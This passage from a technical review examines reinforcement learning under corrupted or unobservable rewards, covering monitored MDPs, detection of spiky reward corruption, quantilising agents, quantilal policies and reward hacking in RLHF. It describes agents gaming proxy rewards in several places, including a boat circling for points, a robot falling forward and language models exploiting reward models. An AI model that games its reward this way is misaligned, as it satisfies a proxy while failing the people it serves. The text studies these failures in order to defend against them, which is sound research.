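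*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why optimistic exploration fails when an agent must give up reward to observe reward. In its example, the agent is in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing the button reduces its reward. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, because the agent earns the coin's value even without seeing it.

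An optimistic agent starts by expecting the highest possible value from both coins. It takes the near coin without pressing the button, because the other coin is farther away and pressing the button carries a penalty. It doesn't observe the coin's reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and repeats the same choice forever. Parisi and colleagues note that UCRL2 and similar algorithms have this weakness. To learn the best policy, the agent has to take an action it already knows is inferior.

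Parisi and colleagues' own algorithm separates exploration from the pursuit of reward. At each step $t$, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and divides $\log t$ by the number of times it has tried that pair. If the result exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for that state and takes that action, even if it looks unpromising. Otherwise it acts on its current estimates. With a threshold of 1, after a million steps it explores only if it has tried some pair fewer than 14 times. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit, provided it can reach every state and observe each reward in at least some circumstances.

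*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* replaces this limit with a bound on the number of steps, which is polynomial in the size of the problem and holds even if the agent can never see some of the rewards. The algorithm assumes that such rewards have the lowest possible value, but this caution can keep the agent from looking for a reward that is merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore alternates between two modes, one of which is only for observing rewards that the agent has not yet seen. It learned faster than the algorithm of Parisi and colleagues in four dozen test environments. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* argues that having to observe the reward of every action in every state still limits where an agent can use a learned model of the reward.

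A penalty for making observations would change the regret bound for decoupled feedback only slightly. Even if the agent lost a fixed amount of reward at every step of its learning phase, the losses would stop when that phase ended, and average regret would still tend to zero.

Monitored MDPs, however, do not deal with false rewards. Parisi and colleagues and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or a blank. The second paper points out that a monitor could in principle return any number, for example always 0, and introduces the assumption to exclude such cases. An agent that relies on this assumption would believe the reading in the shower.

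## Detecting corrupt states when the true reward varies smoothly

An agent that can observe each state's reward only from that state can still compare it with the rewards of similar states. If the house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and about 0.1 everywhere within a metre of it, the shower reading is suspicious. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) turn this comparison into a method for finding corrupt states. They assume that similar states have similar true rewards, and that corrupt rewards stand out from those of nearby states, which they call "spiky" corruption.

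### Distance and conflicts

The designers first supply a distance $d(s,s')$ between every two states. It measures how much the true rewards of the two states could differ, so it need not be the number of steps between them. The true reward must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change:

$$|\dot R(s)-\dot R(s')| \;\le\; d(s,s') \quad\text{for all } s, s'$$

Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. Two uncorrupted states never conflict, so at least one state in every conflicting pair is corrupt. To find out which one, the agent counts the conflicts of each state:

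$$V(s)=\big|\{s' : |\hat R(s)-\hat R(s')|>d(s,s')\}\big|$$

Corruption is spiky if corrupt states have more conflicts than uncorrupted ones.

Smoothness alone would not get around the No Free Lunch theorem, because the reversed rewards of an environment's twin vary just as smoothly as the originals. The requirement that corrupt states stand out excludes the twin. If the original has no corruption, its observed rewards, which the twin shares, contain no conflicts, so the twin's corrupt states do not stand out.

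### The algorithm on a line of seven states

The detection algorithm marks states as corrupt in order of their number of conflicts, starting with the highest, until no two unmarked states conflict.

Take a canal with seven sections, where the distance between neighbouring sections is 0.1, between sections two apart 0.2, and so on. Sections 3 and 6 are corrupt. (The numbers are invented.)

| Section | True reward | Observed reward | Conflicts at the start | After marking 3 | After marking 6 |
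|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5 | marked | marked |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | marked |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Section 3 conflicts with every other section except 7, which is far enough away that a difference of 0.3 is acceptable. The algorithm marks section 3 first, then section 6, and then stops because the other five observed rewards are compatible. It finds rewards that are too low as well as too high.

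If the assumptions hold, the algorithm never marks an uncorrupted state. As long as two unmarked states conflict, at least one unmarked state is corrupt, and the ranking places corrupt states before all others. The algorithm can miss a corrupt state only if that state's false reward is compatible with every uncorrupted state.

Mancuso and colleagues also define a total violation, which adds up how far each pair exceeds its permitted difference. The printed formula takes the minimum of zero and the excess, but a maximum seems to be meant:

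$$\sum_{s'}\max\big\{0,\;|\hat R(s)-\hat R(s')|-d(s,s')\big\}$$

With the maximum, a total of zero means that no conflicts remain. If the formula used the minimum instead, conflicting pairs would contribute nothing, and the sum would measure the margin by which the other pairs satisfy the condition.

The algorithm needs the observed rewards of all states, so an agent that starts without them has to explore first. The paper also has an online version, which looks for corruption while the agent is still learning, but early on there may be too little evidence to tell which state is corrupt. If the agent in the canal has seen only sections 2 and 3, each has one conflict, and either could be corrupt. Once the agent has also seen section 4, section 3 has two conflicts and the others have one each.

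### Bounds on the reward of a marked state

After marking a state, the agent no longer trusts its observed reward, but it can still limit the true reward by looking at the unmarked states. Write $N$ for the set of unmarked states, and suppose that their observed rewards are true. By the Lipschitz condition, the true reward of a marked state $s$ lies between

$$L(s)=\max_{s'\in N}\big(\hat R(s')-d(s,s')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad U(s)=\min_{s'\in N}\big(\hat R(s')+d(s,s')\big)$$

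The true reward in section 3 of the canal must be within 0.1 of the 0.4 in section 2 and within 0.1 of the 0.5 in section 4, so it is between 0.4 and 0.5. The same calculation puts the true reward in section 6 between 0.6 and 0.7. The upper and lower limits on a state's true reward are never further apart than twice the distance to the nearest unmarked state.

Mancuso and colleagues build a regret bound from the difference between the upper and lower limits. One way to derive such a bound is to let $G^U_t(\pi)$ and $G^L_t(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would collect in expectation if every marked state had its upper or lower limit as its reward. No policy can truly earn more than the best value of $G^U_t$, and the agent truly earns at least $G^L_t(\pi)$. Hence

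$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}G^U_t(\pi')-G^L_t(\pi)$$

The boat has to cross both corrupt sections once to get from section 1 to section 7. The limits are 0.1 apart in each, so a boat that takes the direct route and stays in section 7 has a regret of at most 0.2, however long it runs.

The bound is less reassuring if a marked state might be the best place to stay. Suppose the best unmarked state has a reward of 0.7 and a marked state has a true reward between 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that plans with the lower limits stays in the unmarked state and may lose up to 0.2 at every step, so its average regret need not tend to zero.

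However, regret is zero if some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states. The agent knows exactly what that policy earns, because the policy visits only states with true readings. If the agent chooses the policy with the highest $G^L_t$, it will certainly earn at least as much. This applies to a boat that starts in section 7, since it can stay there without knowing what sections 3 and 6 are worth.

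### Two gridworlds

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* tests the method in two small gridworlds. The best possible policy collects 64 in true reward in both. An agent trained on the corrupt reward collected 73 in observed reward but 48 in true reward. The agent that detected corrupt states collected 64 in true reward in both worlds.

Detection slowed learning. In one world, the detecting agent needed 1.81 times as many episodes as an agent that saw the true reward, and in the other it needed 2.08 times as many.

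In the OnTheWay world, the best route seems to cross corrupt squares. The paper's drawing gives two of these squares a true reward of 6, but only 8 fits both the Lipschitz condition and the optimum of 64. If 8 is right, the condition for zero regret does not hold in that world, yet the agent still found the best policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because crossing a marked square can be the best choice even when its reward is assumed to be at the lower limit.

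These results show that the method works where its assumptions hold. Both worlds are tiny, and the designers knew a suitable distance in advance.

### Choosing which rewards to ask about

When the marked states keep the regret bound above zero, the agent could ask a person for those states' true rewards. If questions have to be limited, Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking the ones that would reduce the regret bound most.

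The state with the most uncertain reward isn't always the best one to ask about. Suppose the agent can stay in any state, and the best unmarked state has a reward of 0.7. The true reward is between 0.1 and 0.6 in marked state A, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in marked state B. A's reward is more uncertain, but A can't be better than the best unmarked state, so asking about it leaves the regret bound at 0.2 per step. Asking about B reduces the bound to zero. Knowing B's true reward can also narrow the limits for other marked states nearby.

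*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) anticipates the idea, observing that a reward function often reflects one user's preferences and so can't be specified before asking that user. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea into a practical algorithm. David Lindner also co-wrote the paper on spiky corruption.

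Their agent can move around cheaply but has to ask an expert about rewards. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and a list of policies that might be optimal. For each question, it does the following:

1. It finds the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
2. It asks the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about that difference.
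3. It updates its beliefs about the reward function and, from time to time, its list of policies.

In the introductory example, a robot has only four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes might be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. An agent that wanted to know every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

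Lindner and colleagues report similar or better performance than earlier methods with significantly fewer questions, in tests that include a driving task and simulated robots with continuous movements. These tests are much larger than the two gridworlds. But in their model the expert's answers are at worst noisy or indirect, and no state is corrupt. They also aim for a good policy with few questions and do not use the regret bound that Mancuso and colleagues want to reduce.

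### When corruption is not spiky

When corrupt states outnumber the uncorrupted states they conflict with, the algorithm can mark the uncorrupted ones as corrupt. Suppose sections 3 and 6 of the canal are repaired, but a fault now adds 0.3 to the reward in sections 4 to 7. The observed rewards are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. Each of the three uncorrupted sections conflicts with all four corrupt ones, while each corrupt section has only three conflicts. The algorithm marks sections 1, 2 and 3 and then stops, because the false rewards are compatible with each other. It also computes a lower limit of 0.7 for section 3, where the true reward is 0.4.

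If the corruption covers the whole canal evenly, as when every reward is reversed, no conflicts arise. The agent then settles at the wrong end and loses 0.4 per step.

A single corrupt state among uncorrupted neighbours can do much less damage without being detected. If its false reward is compatible with all of its neighbours' rewards, then both the false and the true reward lie within the limits those neighbours set, so the error is at most twice the distance to the nearest uncorrupted state. In a corrupt region, this distance is larger towards the middle, so the false reward can rise gradually in that direction without being detected.

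Spiky corruption seems plausible for a sensor that fails in one spot, but less plausible for a badly written reward function, which may be wrong in the same way across many similar states. In the boat race, the targets give false points wherever the boat hits them, and circling in the lagoon takes the boat through many positions. Whether the lagoon stands out depends on which positions the designers treat as similar to it.

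### Where the distance comes from

Which observed rewards count as spikes depends on the distance set between neighbouring sections. In the original canal, this distance is 0.1, so sections 3 and 6 conflict with their neighbours. If the designers had set it to 0.6, all seven observed rewards would be compatible, and the agent would stay in section 3 for its observed reward of 1 and lose 0.3 per step. With a distance of 0.05, uncorrupted sections would conflict with each other, and the algorithm would mark some of them too.

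The agent can't estimate the right distance from its observations alone. A sharp rise in observed reward may come from a corrupt state or from a real feature of the task, such as a goal that gives reward only when the agent reaches it exactly. To learn how quickly true rewards change, the agent would first have to know which rewards are true.

Unknown smoothness is a problem even without corruption. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, studies bandits with a continuous range of options, where the agent doesn't know how smoothly the mean reward varies. This makes regret grow as a higher power of time, because the agent has to explore while also collecting reward, whereas in many other statistical problems unknown smoothness adds only a logarithmic factor to the error. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) avoids most of this loss by assuming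 self-similarity, which roughly means that the function is about as rough at one scale as at another. The agent can then estimate the smoothness from its data, but somebody again has to supply the extra assumption.

Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, combine smooth rewards with a corruption budget $C$. They also assume a known distance, and use it so that the agent can generalise from the options it has tried to infinitely many others. Their bound depends on a number $z$, the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of regions needed to cover the near-optimal options grows as the regions shrink. Against a strong adversary with a known budget, and leaving out logarithms, regret is at most of order

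$$t^{\frac{z+1}{z+2}}+C^{\frac{1}{z+1}}\,t^{\frac{z}{z+1}}$$

and they prove that the second term is unavoidable. It reflects how cheaply an adversary can hide one good region among many. With $z=1$, a million rounds and a budget of 100, there is room for about 100 regions of width 0.01, and the agent visits each about 10,000 times if it treats them alike. Lowering the reward by 0.01 on every visit to the best region uses up the budget of 100. The agent then loses about 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total, which is a hundred times the budget.

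Kang and colleagues' algorithm widens its confidence intervals to allow for corruption, but it does not compare a suspicious reward with its neighbours to check whether it is corrupt, so it is not a substitute for detecting spikes. Like the other bounds based on a corruption budget, theirs is uninformative if the agent keeps returning to a state whose reward is always false.

Methods outside reinforcement learning can estimate a smooth function and its outliers together. Gaussian process regression predicts a function's value at one point from its values at similar points. Majal and Chughtai (2026), in *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling*, give each observation its own estimate of contamination and learn these estimates along with the model's parameters. On synthetic and real data, their method was competitive with other robust methods and sometimes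 better. A similar method might let an agent adjust its measure of distance between states while it looks for corrupt ones, but the outliers would still need to look different from the rest of the data. The running time of Majal and Chughtai's method grows with the cube of the number of observations.

A learned measure of distance already helps to detect faulty rewards in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people prefer, and the language model may learn to produce responses that score well without being good. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model whose internal representation retains mainly the information relevant to human preferences. In that representation, responses that exploit the reward model lie unusually far from those the language model gave before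 reinforcement learning. The method measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the earlier responses vary in each direction, and uses it to detect such responses and discourage them during training.

However, Mancuso and colleagues' algorithm finds conflicts by comparing the rewards of similar states, whereas the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the ordinary ones, so it could also flag a response that is unusual because it is very good. It also doesn't provide limits on the true reward, and therefore gives no regret bound. Nobody seems to have published a version of the spiky detection algorithm that learns its distance, or a test of it in an environment much larger than the original gridworlds.

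## Choosing at random among high-reward options

An agent that has only ordinary reward feedback, and no reason to expect corrupt states to stand out from their neighbours, may never find out which states are corrupt, but it can still avoid depending on any single state. The Bayesian agents that failed in easy environments each settled in one state, which in the worst case was corrupt. If the agent picks at random among many states that look good, a few corrupt states can't make a bad pick likely, wherever they are.

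### The quantilising agent

Everitt and colleagues call this a quantilising agent. It has a threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and works as follows:

1. It walks at random until it has visited every state.
2. It lists the candidates, which are the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$.
3. It picks one candidate, each with equal probability, goes there and stays for the rest of the run.

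A quantilising house robot would look for many ways to get a high observed reward, then pick one at random. If it found 50 genuine ones and the shower, it would have about a 2 percent chance of ending up in the shower.

To bound the regret, suppose that there are $m$ candidates and that at most $q$ states are corrupt. At worst, all the corrupt states are candidates and have a true reward of 0. The other candidates have a true reward of at least $\delta$, because their readings are correct. The agent picks one of these with probability at least $1-q/m$, so it expects to earn at least $\delta(1-q/m)$ per step. No policy can earn more than 1, so in the long run the average regret is at most

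$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{m}\right)$$

In an easy environment, high true rewards are common, which the proof takes to mean that at least $(1-\delta)S$ of the $S$ states are candidates. The bound then becomes

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)S}\right)$$

A higher threshold makes the uncorrupted candidates better but also leaves fewer of them, so the corrupt ones may make up a larger share. Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $(1-\delta)^2=q/S$. The best threshold is therefore $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/S}$, and the bound at that threshold is

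$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi^\delta,t)\;\le\;1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/S}\right)^2$$

The table gives the result for 1,000 states.

| Corrupt states | Share of all states | Best threshold | Candidates, at least | Chance of a corrupt pick, at most | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.97 | 32 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 | 100 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 40 | 4% | 0.80 | 200 | 20% | 0.36 |
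| 250 | 25% | 0.50 | 500 | 50% | 0.75 |

With 1,000 risky states, the two Bayesian agents can have an average regret of 0.999 even if only two states are corrupt, so choosing at random among high-reward options is a large improvement. But the bound shrinks only with the square root of the share of states that are corrupt. With a single corrupt state, the bound reaches 0.01 only at about 40,000 states.

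The bound never reaches zero if $q$ is above 0, and a longer run doesn't help, because the agent picks only once. Total regret can therefore grow in proportion to time. No agent can avoid this completely. In the earlier example with five states, two of which may be corrupt, the readings 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 might all be correct, or states 1 and 5 might really be worth 1 and 0.2. Whichever state the agent is in, its losses in these two environments add up to at least 0.4 per step, so its average regret is at least 0.2 in one of them. The theorem's bound for this example is 0.86, which is higher than the worst possible regret. The theorem is useful only when there are many states and few are corrupt.

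If the designers underestimate $q$, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, if they choose a threshold of 0.9 because they expect ten corrupt states in 1,000, but there are 50, the regret bound rises from 0.19 to 0.55. A majority vote, by contrast, can go from certainly right to certainly wrong when one more state is corrupt than the designers assumed.

Everitt and colleagues compare their agent to a version of the sorting algorithm Quicksort that shuffles its input first. Quicksort is fast on most inputs but slow on a few, and shuffling prevents anyone from preparing a slow one. They add that randomisation would achieve nothing if the environment placed the corrupt states at random. This claim seems too strong, because a maximising agent would still seek out any state with an inflated reward reading.

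### Which states the bound counts

The condition on high rewards applies to the true rewards of risky states, but the agent selects candidates by the observed rewards of all states. The proof switches from one to the other without explanation, which matters in two cases.

Corruption can also lower the observed reward of a good state. With 100 states, one of them corrupt, and a threshold of 0.9, at least ten states have a true reward of 0.9 or more. If the corrupt state is one of these and its observed reward falls below the threshold, there may be only nine candidates instead of the ten assumed in the proof. The bound still holds because the only corrupt state has been excluded, so all nine candidates are good. The adversary does more harm by making a bad state look good, which produces eleven candidates, one of them bad. In general, the chance of a bad pick is at most $q/((1-\delta)S+q)$,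 slightly lower than the theorem's figure.

Safe states are a more serious problem, because Everitt and colleagues explicitly don't assume that safe states have high rewards. Suppose 900 of 1,000 states are safe but worth almost nothing, and ten of the 100 risky ones are corrupt. The formula with $S=1{,}000$ gives a threshold of 0.9 and a bound of 0.19. But as few as ten risky states may have a true reward of 0.9 or more. The ten corrupt states may also be candidates, so the agent may pick a bad state half of the time, and the correct bound is 0.55. Counting only risky states in the formula fixes this. The corrupt share is then 10 percent, the best threshold is 0.68 and the bound is 0.53. If there are no safe states, the theorem holds unchanged.

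### Why other random policies don't help

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already act at random some of the time. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy usually takes the action that looks best, but in a small fraction of steps it picks one at random. A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value.

Everitt and colleagues give an example where neither $\varepsilon$-greedy nor softmax exploration protects the agent. There are two states and many actions. One action leads to a good state, where the true and observed rewards are both just under 1. All the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With 100 actions, an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent that acts at random in a tenth of its steps reaches the good state in 0.1 percent of all steps. The good action has a slightly lower observed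 reward than the other 99, so a softmax agent takes it less than 1 percent of the time, however random its policy is. Both agents have an average regret close to 1. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead of the 100 actions, so its average regret is about a half.

The agent's protection depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If they describe the corrupt region as many states instead of one, $q$ is larger and the guarantee weaker. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilising agent could choose from a wide range of winning policies by giving up that much observed reward. This helps only if the ways of winning greatly outnumber the ways of circling.

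### When the agent has to keep moving

In most tasks, an agent cannot collect reward by standing still. A delivery robot, for example, earns its reward at customers' doors and has to drive between them. Letting it choose at random among policies with high observed reward fails if there are many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, because most of those policies may then get their reward from that state.

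Everitt and colleagues therefore record where each policy's reward comes from. They assume that the environment is unichain, meaning that under any stationary policy $\pi$, the long-run share of time $\rho_\pi(s)$ the agent spends in state $s$ doesn't depend on where it started. State $s$ contributes $\rho_\pi(s)\hat R(s)$ to the policy. A set of $m$ states supports the policy at level $\delta$ if each contributes at least $\delta/m$. Suppose a policy cycles through four states, two with observed reward 1 and two with observed reward 0. Each rewarding state contributes 1/4, so together these two support the policy at level 1/2.

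The general quantilising agent then does the following:

1. It estimates the contributions of all states to all stationary policies.
2. It chooses sets of states that don't overlap, each of which supports some policy at level $\delta$, so that the sets contain as many states as possible in total.
3. It picks one of these states at random and follows the policy that the state's set supports.

Let $M$ be the total number of states in the sets. If policy $i$ has a set of $m_i$ states, of which $q_i$ are corrupt, it earns at least $\delta(1-q_i/m_i)$ in true reward per step. The agent picks it with probability $m_i/M$, so its expected reward is at least

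$$\sum_i \frac{m_i}{M}\,\delta\left(1-\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right)=\frac{\delta}{M}\sum_i(m_i-q_i)\;\ge\;\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{M}\right)$$

Average regret is therefore at most $1-\delta(1-q/M)$, the same bound as for the simple agent. A policy that gets its reward from many states is more likely to be picked, which is sensible because those states are less likely to all be corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues present the simple agent as a special case, but an environment where the agent can stay in any state isn't strictly unichain, because a policy that always stays put ends up wherever it began. The argument still works if each policy moves to one particular state and stays there.

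Travel between rewarding states makes the bound weak. If the delivery robot drives for nine steps before every delivery, it spends a tenth of its time in rewarding states. The contributions to any of its policies then add up to at most 0.1, so $\delta$ can't exceed 0.1, and the bound is at least 0.9 even without corruption. Much of this weakness comes from comparing the robot with a policy that earns 1 per step. If every policy has to drive as much, the best one also earns only 0.1, and the same proof gives a regret of at most $0.1-0.1(1-q/M)=0.1\,q/M$. A designer would need to know roughly how much the best policy can earn to use this sharper bound.

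The general agent is purely theoretical because its first step is infeasible in all but the smallest environments. A grid of 25 tiles with five actions has $5^{25}$ stationary policies, about $3\times10^{17}$.

### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues also tested the quantilising agent in the small grid where Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. One of the grid's 25 tiles is corrupt, and one, two or four are goals that give a reward of 0.9. Empty tiles give 0.1. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The theorem's best threshold for one corrupt state in 25 is 0.8.

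With $k$ goal tiles, each of these thresholds gives the same $k+1$ candidates, the goals and the corrupt tile. The agent picks a goal with probability $k/(k+1)$, so its average true reward should be about $0.9k/(k+1)$. The table compares this prediction with the true rewards that Everitt and colleagues report, averaged over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Goal tiles | Predicted | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Softmax | Q-learning |
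|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The prediction fits for two and four goals. Individual runs vary widely because the agent settles permanently on a tile worth either 0.9 or 0. The mean of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.04, and all six results are within slightly more than two standard errors of the prediction.

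With one goal, the result at the lowest threshold is somewhat low and the other two are far too low. The threshold shouldn't matter, since the goal and the corrupt tile are the only candidates in all three cases. The paper's text doesn't explain why the results differ.

The grid breaks the theorem's condition on high true rewards, because at most four of its 25 tiles have a true reward above 0.1, but that can't explain the low results. The bound $\delta(1-q/m)$ on the agent's reward uses the actual number of candidates and doesn't depend on how common high rewards are. With one goal and a threshold of 0.8, it guarantees $0.8\times\tfrac12=0.4$, but the agent earned 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it guarantees 0.25, but the agent earned 0.13. The program therefore probably departed from the definition, perhaps by settling before it had visited the goal.

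### Sampling from behaviour that people trust

Picking uniformly among states makes sense only if good states are common, but in large environments most possibilities are worthless. Designers may also know more about how people behave than about how many states are corrupt. The original form of quantilisation, proposed by Jessica Taylor at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this knowledge. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), her quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its own objective and draws at random from the top fraction $p$ of the distribution.

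This can make an action at most $1/p$ times as likely as it was before. If every action $a$ has some hidden cost $c(a)\ge0$, and $D(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are its probabilities under the base distribution and the quantiliser, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1p\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantiliser that draws from the top 10 percent therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1 percent has at most a hundred times. Using this bound requires knowing that the base distribution rarely leads to high cost, but doesn't require knowing which actions are costly.

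The theorem about corrupt states is essentially a special case. The base distribution is uniform over the $S$ states, and a corrupt state has a cost of 1, so the average cost is $q/S$. The candidates make up at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states. The quantilising agent's expected cost, which is its probability of picking a corrupt state, is therefore at most $q/((1-\delta)S)$.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's results in terms of true reward. Suppose that, for the demonstrated actions, the observed reward never understates the true reward and overstates it by at most $\lambda$ on average. Then the quantiliser's expected true reward is at least its expected observed reward minus $\lambda/p$.

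As an invented example of how this affects the choice of $p$, suppose 90 percent of a person's actions have an observed reward of 0.5, 9 percent have 0.9 and 1 percent have 1, and $\lambda=0.01$. Imitating the person guarantees $0.541-0.01\approx0.53$. Drawing from the top 10 percent guarantees $0.91-0.1=0.81$. Drawing from the top 1 percent guarantees only $1-1=0$, because all of the hidden loss may lie in those few actions.

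No other strategy has a better guarantee under this assumption. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base distribution does, all the hidden loss falls on that action in the worst case. If it takes an action that the base distribution never includes, the loss has no limit. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the same problem affects an agent that maximises a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. Such an agent still tends to settle on one action, which may be the one with the hidden loss.

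The assumption that rewards are never understated matters because, if some actions are better than they look, their hidden gains can mask large losses elsewhere in the average. When hidden gains are at most $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $c(1-p)/p$. Carey shows that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee always comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation.

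Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. Each quantiliser learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest observed reward. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, the maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than the maximising agent in all three tasks.

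Quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. One that used the top 1 percent clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the distribution the theorem is about, and that it learns from a limited sample of demonstrations. The theorem covers neither source of error.

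There is also a limit to how much a quantiliser can achieve safely. If the base distribution solves a problem once in a billion attempts, $p$ has to be about one in a billion for the quantiliser to solve it reliably. The guarantee then allows an expected cost of up to a billion times the base distribution's. Quantilisation is most useful for tasks that people already do well fairly often. Another possible advantage, mentioned by MIRI, is that a quantiliser is unlikely to hand its task to a maximising agent if people rarely do so.

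### Quantilal policies

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent draws from the top tenth of the base distribution at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the agent draws once from the top tenth of whole sequences, the factor is only 10, but the agent may gain very little at each step.

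For a known MDP there is a better way, which limits how often the agent visits each state. It requires a reference policy $\sigma$ that people trust. Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ now be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. Suppose that under the reference policy the observed reward overstates the true reward by $\eta$ per step on average. The worst case for another policy is that all of this overstatement is in the state whose share of time the policy has increased by the largest factor. The true reward of $\pi$ is therefore at least

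$$\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\hat R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_\sigma(s)}$$

A quantilal policy maximises this quantity.

In a two-state model of the boat race where human players spend 98 percent of their time racing and 2 percent circling in the lagoon, $\eta=0.02$. A boat that always circles has an observed reward of 1, but it visits the lagoon 50 times as often as the players do. Its guaranteed reward under the formula is therefore $1-0.02\times50=0$, which equals its true reward. The highest guarantee is 0.784, for a boat that divides its time just as the players do. It can't safely do better, because under the formula the overstated reward could be in either state. In an environment with more choice, the agent could spend more time in states that have a high observed reward and that the players already visit often.

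A designer can calculate quantilal policies efficiently, unlike the policy of the general quantilising agent. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to find an exact quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, if each step is weighted less than the last by a constant factor. The policy need only depend on the present state, but it may have to choose actions at random. The calculation requires the transition function and the reference policy's shares of time, so an agent without this knowledge must learn it first.

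### Staying close to a reference policy

Quantilal policies limit the largest ratio between the agent's behaviour and the reference policy's. Other methods limit an average instead, which is easier with neural networks. These guarantees all compare the agent with the reference policy rather than the best policy, so they don't imply that regret is small. If the reference is human behaviour and people do badly at the task, an agent that does slightly better satisfies the guarantee but may still have a large average regret.

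*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a good observed reward as one that correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimises such a reward but earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed correlates with short commuting times as long as people drive normally, but a policy optimised for average speed earns less true reward than typical human driving.

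One can calculate how much a correlation guarantees. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the reference policy, and let $r$ be their correlation. Suppose a new policy raises the observed reward by $x$. Let $w$ be the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's for each state and action, and let $\chi^2$ be the reference policy's average of $(w-1)^2$, which measures how far the new policy has moved. The part of the true reward that the observed reward doesn't predict has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true reward changes by at least

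$$r\,x-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-x^2)}$$

For a quantiliser that keeps the top fraction $p$ of the reference policy's choices, $\chi^2=1/p-1$. If the observed rewards follow a normal distribution and $r=0.8$, keeping the top half guarantees a gain of 0.28 standard deviations in true reward, and keeping the top fifth guarantees 0.26. The formula allows a loss of 0.06 for the top tenth and 3.6 for the top hundredth. Even a correlation as high as 0.8 guarantees a gain only under mild selection, because it barely constrains true reward in the rare cases that strong selection keeps.

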